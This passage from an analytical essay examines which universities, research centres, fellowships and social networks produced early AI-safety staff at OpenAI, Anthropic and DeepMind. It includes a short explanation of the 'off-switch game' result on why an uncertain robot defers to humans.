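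Ordinary algorithms give honest users almost no guarantees when others manipulate the data, and Christiano's thesis begins to fix that. The data can include the feedback that defines a system's objective, so the subject is close to alignment, though not quite the same. His alignment research was mostly separate from the thesis. His website lists papers on human preferences, amplification and debate with coauthors from OpenAI and DeepMind, and work on quantum randomness with Vazirani.

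Of the nine, Shah wrote a thesis on safety and Christiano wrote one on something close. The other seven must have learned alignment elsewhere, and Christiano probably learned most of it elsewhere too. If two of the eight theses were related to safety and the university made no difference, the chance that both came from Berkeley would be one in 28. If only Shah's thesis is counted, the chance that it came from Berkeley would be one in four.

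The new records also raise Stanford's confirmed doctorates among the 54 early staff from four to seven, and its count of people with any Stanford degree from six to nine. Ziegler's degrees raise MIT's any-degree count from three to four. Berkeley and Stanford still have 75% of the three universities' any-degree entries. Stanford's larger lead is partly a result of where the search took place, since nobody has checked the thesis archives of Oxford, Toronto or MIT for the 35 people whose doctoral universities are still unknown.

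### Research centres and their alumni

Oxford had a research centre that studied AI risk long before Berkeley did. The table lists the best-known centre or group at each university, how many early safety staff earned doctorates at that university, and how many are known to have belonged to the centre or group.

| University | Centre or group | Started | Early staff with doctorates | Known members of the centre |
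|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oxford | Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 0 | 0 |
| Cambridge | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | 0 | 0 |
| Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | 2 | 1 |
| Stanford | Center for AI Safety | late 2010s | 7 | 0 |
| MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group | 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| NYU | Alignment Research Group | by 2022 | 1 | 0 |
| Toronto and Mila | No comparable centre by 2022 | – | 0 | – |

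The centres' founding dates do not match the hiring pattern well. The universities with the two oldest centres have no confirmed former members among frontier safety staff, and the university with the most opened its centre after nearly all of them had left.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, may have mattered more than its zero in a count of degrees suggests. It was a research institute with many philosophers, and it also took interns and early-career researchers whose degrees came from elsewhere and so aren't counted under Oxford. William Saunders, for example, interned there, then started a machine learning doctorate, dropped out, and later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

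The Stanford Center for AI Safety would be an unlikely source of alignment researchers even if it were older. Two of its three directors are professors of aeronautics and astronautics. Of the 39 graduate students it lists, two give alignment as their subject and one mentions interpretability. Seven work on navigation or satellite positioning, four of them on lunar applications. This is the kind of safety that matters for aircraft and cars, which is not what Anthropic's first teams worked on. The list shows current students, so the mix may have been different a few years ago.

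If one Stanford group did supply safety staff, Goodman's is a better candidate. He advised Ouyang and also Jesse Mu, who later went to Anthropic. But two people are weak evidence for singling out a group, and Goodman studies how people think and use language.

Berkeley's centre, known as CHAI, is much closer to what the labs do. Its students worked on alignment from the beginning. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and his advisers published the "off-switch game", in which a robot is considering an action worth *u* to a human but doesn't know what *u* is. The robot can act, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let the human decide. A human who knows *u* will allow the action only if *u* is positive, so waiting is worth

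E[max(*u*, 0)]

on average, which is never less than the robot could get by choosing for itself. Suppose *u* is equally likely to be 3 or −2. Acting is worth 0.5 on average and waiting is worth 1.5, because the human blocks the bad case. If the robot is certain about *u*, waiting gains it nothing. Uncertainty about what people want therefore gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is clearly an alignment thesis. He came to Berkeley with a master's from MIT and turned to safety research only after he arrived, which is good evidence that Berkeley trained him as a safety researcher. But he then returned to MIT as a professor, so his training at Berkeley led to an alignment group at MIT rather than adding to the labs' staff.

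Many CHAI alumni did something similar. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists 15 former doctoral students and their later jobs:

- Five work for nonprofits in AI safety: FAR AI (two), the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, METR, and MATS.
- Four are at frontier labs: Shah and Michael Dennis at Google DeepMind, and Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer at OpenAI. Only Shah and Toyer are described as working on a safety team.
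- Three became professors, at MIT, Princeton and Stanford.
- Three went to other companies.

Shah is the only one of the four who finished before 2023, so CHAI can explain at most one early recruit and a modest number of later ones. None of the 15 is listed at Anthropic, though some entries look several years old.

Even Shah was partly gathered rather than trained. He started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. The centre gave him two advisers and a thesis subject, but apparently not his motive for working on safety. Daniel Filan had worked on AI safety with Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter in 2016, before the Berkeley doctorate that CHAI lists. Everitt is on DeepMind's early roster and Hutter had worked with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, so Filan came to Berkeley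 from the same small circle that had already supplied people to DeepMind.

CHAI also attracts people who have finished training elsewhere. Of its seven research fellows, five have doctorates from other universities, including Oxford and Stanford, and one has a Berkeley doctorate in political science. Alex Turner was a research fellow there from 2022 to 2023 and then joined Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. During his doctorate at another university, he had decided to work on safety, partly because he had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He first came to CHAI as an intern in 2018.

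### Students with the same fellowship

A better test would compare students who were equally able and equally interested in safety but studied at different universities. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder that has paid for much of the research on AI risk, accidentally created something close to this when it began supporting doctoral students at several universities in 2018. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) reports that more than 180 students applied for the first seven places, and that the funder looked for strong academic records, technical skill, careful thinking and a wish to study the long-term effects of AI.

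Open Philanthropy used the same criteria for the eight fellows in its 2019 class, the ten in its 2020 class and the five in its 2021 class. (The 2021 announcement gives the number as four but names five people.) The four classes had 30 students, selected from more than 1,130 applications, and cost about $6.9 million.

If Berkeley or Stanford gave students something extra, their fellows should have joined safety teams more often than fellows elsewhere.

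| University | Fellows | Joined a lab's safety staff | Did something else | Not checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Berkeley | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| MIT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Oxford | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| NYU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cambridge and Mila | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other universities | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 30 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

Of the four who joined, Collin Burns (Berkeley) went to OpenAI, while Ethan Perez (NYU), Jesse Mu (Stanford) and Stanislav Fort (Stanford) went to Anthropic. Fort's *Geometric aspects of deep learning* (2021) is another Stanford physics thesis, this one about neural networks. Burns is already on the Superalignment roster, and the other three have written alignment papers with Anthropic colleagues.

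The people in the next column mostly stayed in AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and Smitha Milli works at Meta. Alex Tamkin joined Anthropic but is known mainly for studying how people use its models. Chris Maddison became a professor at Toronto, Aidan Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Noam Brown works on reasoning at OpenAI.

Three of the 17 Berkeley and Stanford fellows (18%) are known to have joined safety teams, compared with one of the 13 others (8%). If the four had been drawn at random from the 30, at least three would have come from Berkeley or Stanford 41% of the time. Even if everyone who joined had come from Berkeley or Stanford, there would have to be at least five of them for a random draw to produce that result less than 5% of the time. The careers of 20 fellows have not been checked, so the true figures could be anywhere from three to 14 of the 17,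 and from one to ten of the 13.

Tracing those 20 people would take a day and would be worth doing, but even complete career records would leave some problems unsolved.

Comparing fellows from different universities may make Berkeley and Stanford look less distinctive than they are, for two reasons. First, the fellows were all already interested in AI risk. If Berkeley's main contribution was to get students interested in the first place, the comparison will miss it. Second, students with no safety group nearby had to find the subject alone, so the fellows from those universities may be unusually determined, and more likely to end up at a lab for that reason.

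The programme also gave its fellows some of the contact with other researchers that a Bay Area student might get just by studying there. Open Philanthropy wanted to build a community as well as fund research, and it planned one or two gatherings a year where fellows could meet each other and other researchers. These gatherings connected fellows who came from New York or Toronto with people in California.

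The distribution of fellowships may be more informative than what the fellows did later. Berkeley and Stanford had 17 of the 30 places. They had 81% of the 21 places that went to Berkeley, Stanford or MIT, close to their 77% share of OpenAI's alumni from those three universities. So the imbalance already existed among doctoral students interested in the long-term effects of AI, before any lab had chosen between them.

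This doesn't show that Berkeley and Stanford produced more such students, because the funder was local and may have known their professors better. Steinhardt advised three of the eight Berkeley fellows, and his Stanford page mentions consulting for Open Philanthropy. Even without favouritism, students whose adviser knows a programme are more likely to hear about it and to write a good application.

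### Funders, friends and housemates

On one account, the universities played only a small part. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think that reducing the risk from AI is among the best ways to do that. The rationalist community grew up around online writing about how to reason well, much of which was also about AI. Both have large groups in the Bay Area. On this view, those groups and their funders persuaded people to work on safety and introduced them to the labs, and some of the members happened to study at Berkeley or Stanford.

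The strongest single piece of evidence concerns two of OpenAI's first safety researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano. Open Philanthropy disclosed, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, that both were advising it and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Amodei's doctorate is from Princeton and Christiano's is from Berkeley, so a count by university separates them even though they had a funder, a house and an employer in common.

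They had also written about safety together before they were colleagues at OpenAI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had authors from several institutions, including Amodei and Chris Olah from Google, Christiano from Berkeley and Steinhardt from Stanford. Three of those four later led safety research at a lab.

People also moved between funders and labs. Catherine Olsson was one of the two people at Open Philanthropy who handled the 2020 fellowships, and by December 2021 she was a core researcher on Anthropic's first interpretability paper. Someone who had handled those fellowships would have known many promising doctoral students, whatever their university.

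The evidence about ordinary staff is weaker. Eleven safety researchers interviewed around 2022 about their careers all knew of effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. But the interviewer came from the same circles and didn't choose a random sample, and by 2022 it would have been hard to work on AI safety without having heard of effective altruism. A fair test would need to ask the same question of machine learning researchers who lived nearby and worked on something else.

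A more awkward problem for the social account is that much of what converted people was reading, which they could have done anywhere. Three of the eleven named *Superintelligence* as a major influence, and three named the careers advice of 80,000 Hours. Perez became more interested in safety during his doctorate at NYU, particularly after reading OpenAI's paper on debate. If ideas spread that easily, a movement built on them should have recruited from good universities everywhere. The social account can explain a surplus from Berkeley and Stanford only if meeting people in person mattered as well. The shared house suggests that it did for two very senior people, but nobody has documented who introduced most of the other early staff to their employers.

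Defenders of the universities can reply that these circles needed support to keep going, and that universities paid for much of it. CHAI offered internships, studentships and research posts to people who wanted to work on safety before many companies would hire them. Andrew Critch's career is a good example of the overlap between the universities and these circles. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in the same city that was central to the rationalist community, before becoming a research scientist at CHAI. He also supports the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that employs Russell's assistant at CHAI.

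Stanford has a similar case in MATS, a mentoring programme that began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, whose co-directors are also affiliated with Stanford's Center for AI Safety. MATS now helps supply staff to all three labs, but it started in 2021, too late for nearly everyone on the early rosters. CHAI also started too late for Christiano, who was already on his way to OpenAI in 2016.

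Open Philanthropy also gave CHAI more than $5 million when the centre opened, so the network offered as the rival explanation to university training helped create the centre that trained Shah and Hadfield-Menell. For Berkeley, it is probably impossible to separate the university's influence from the network's.

There is much less evidence that Stanford trained safety researchers. Its seven early staff came from five departments and none is known to have studied safety there, so the university contributed either by selecting clever people or by letting them meet. McCandlish and Henighan finished physics doctorates in the same department in the same year, then worked on OpenAI's scaling paper and moved to Anthropic. One may have recruited the other, or a third physicist may have recruited both. In that case, Stanford's useful contribution would have been the social connections made in its physics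 department.
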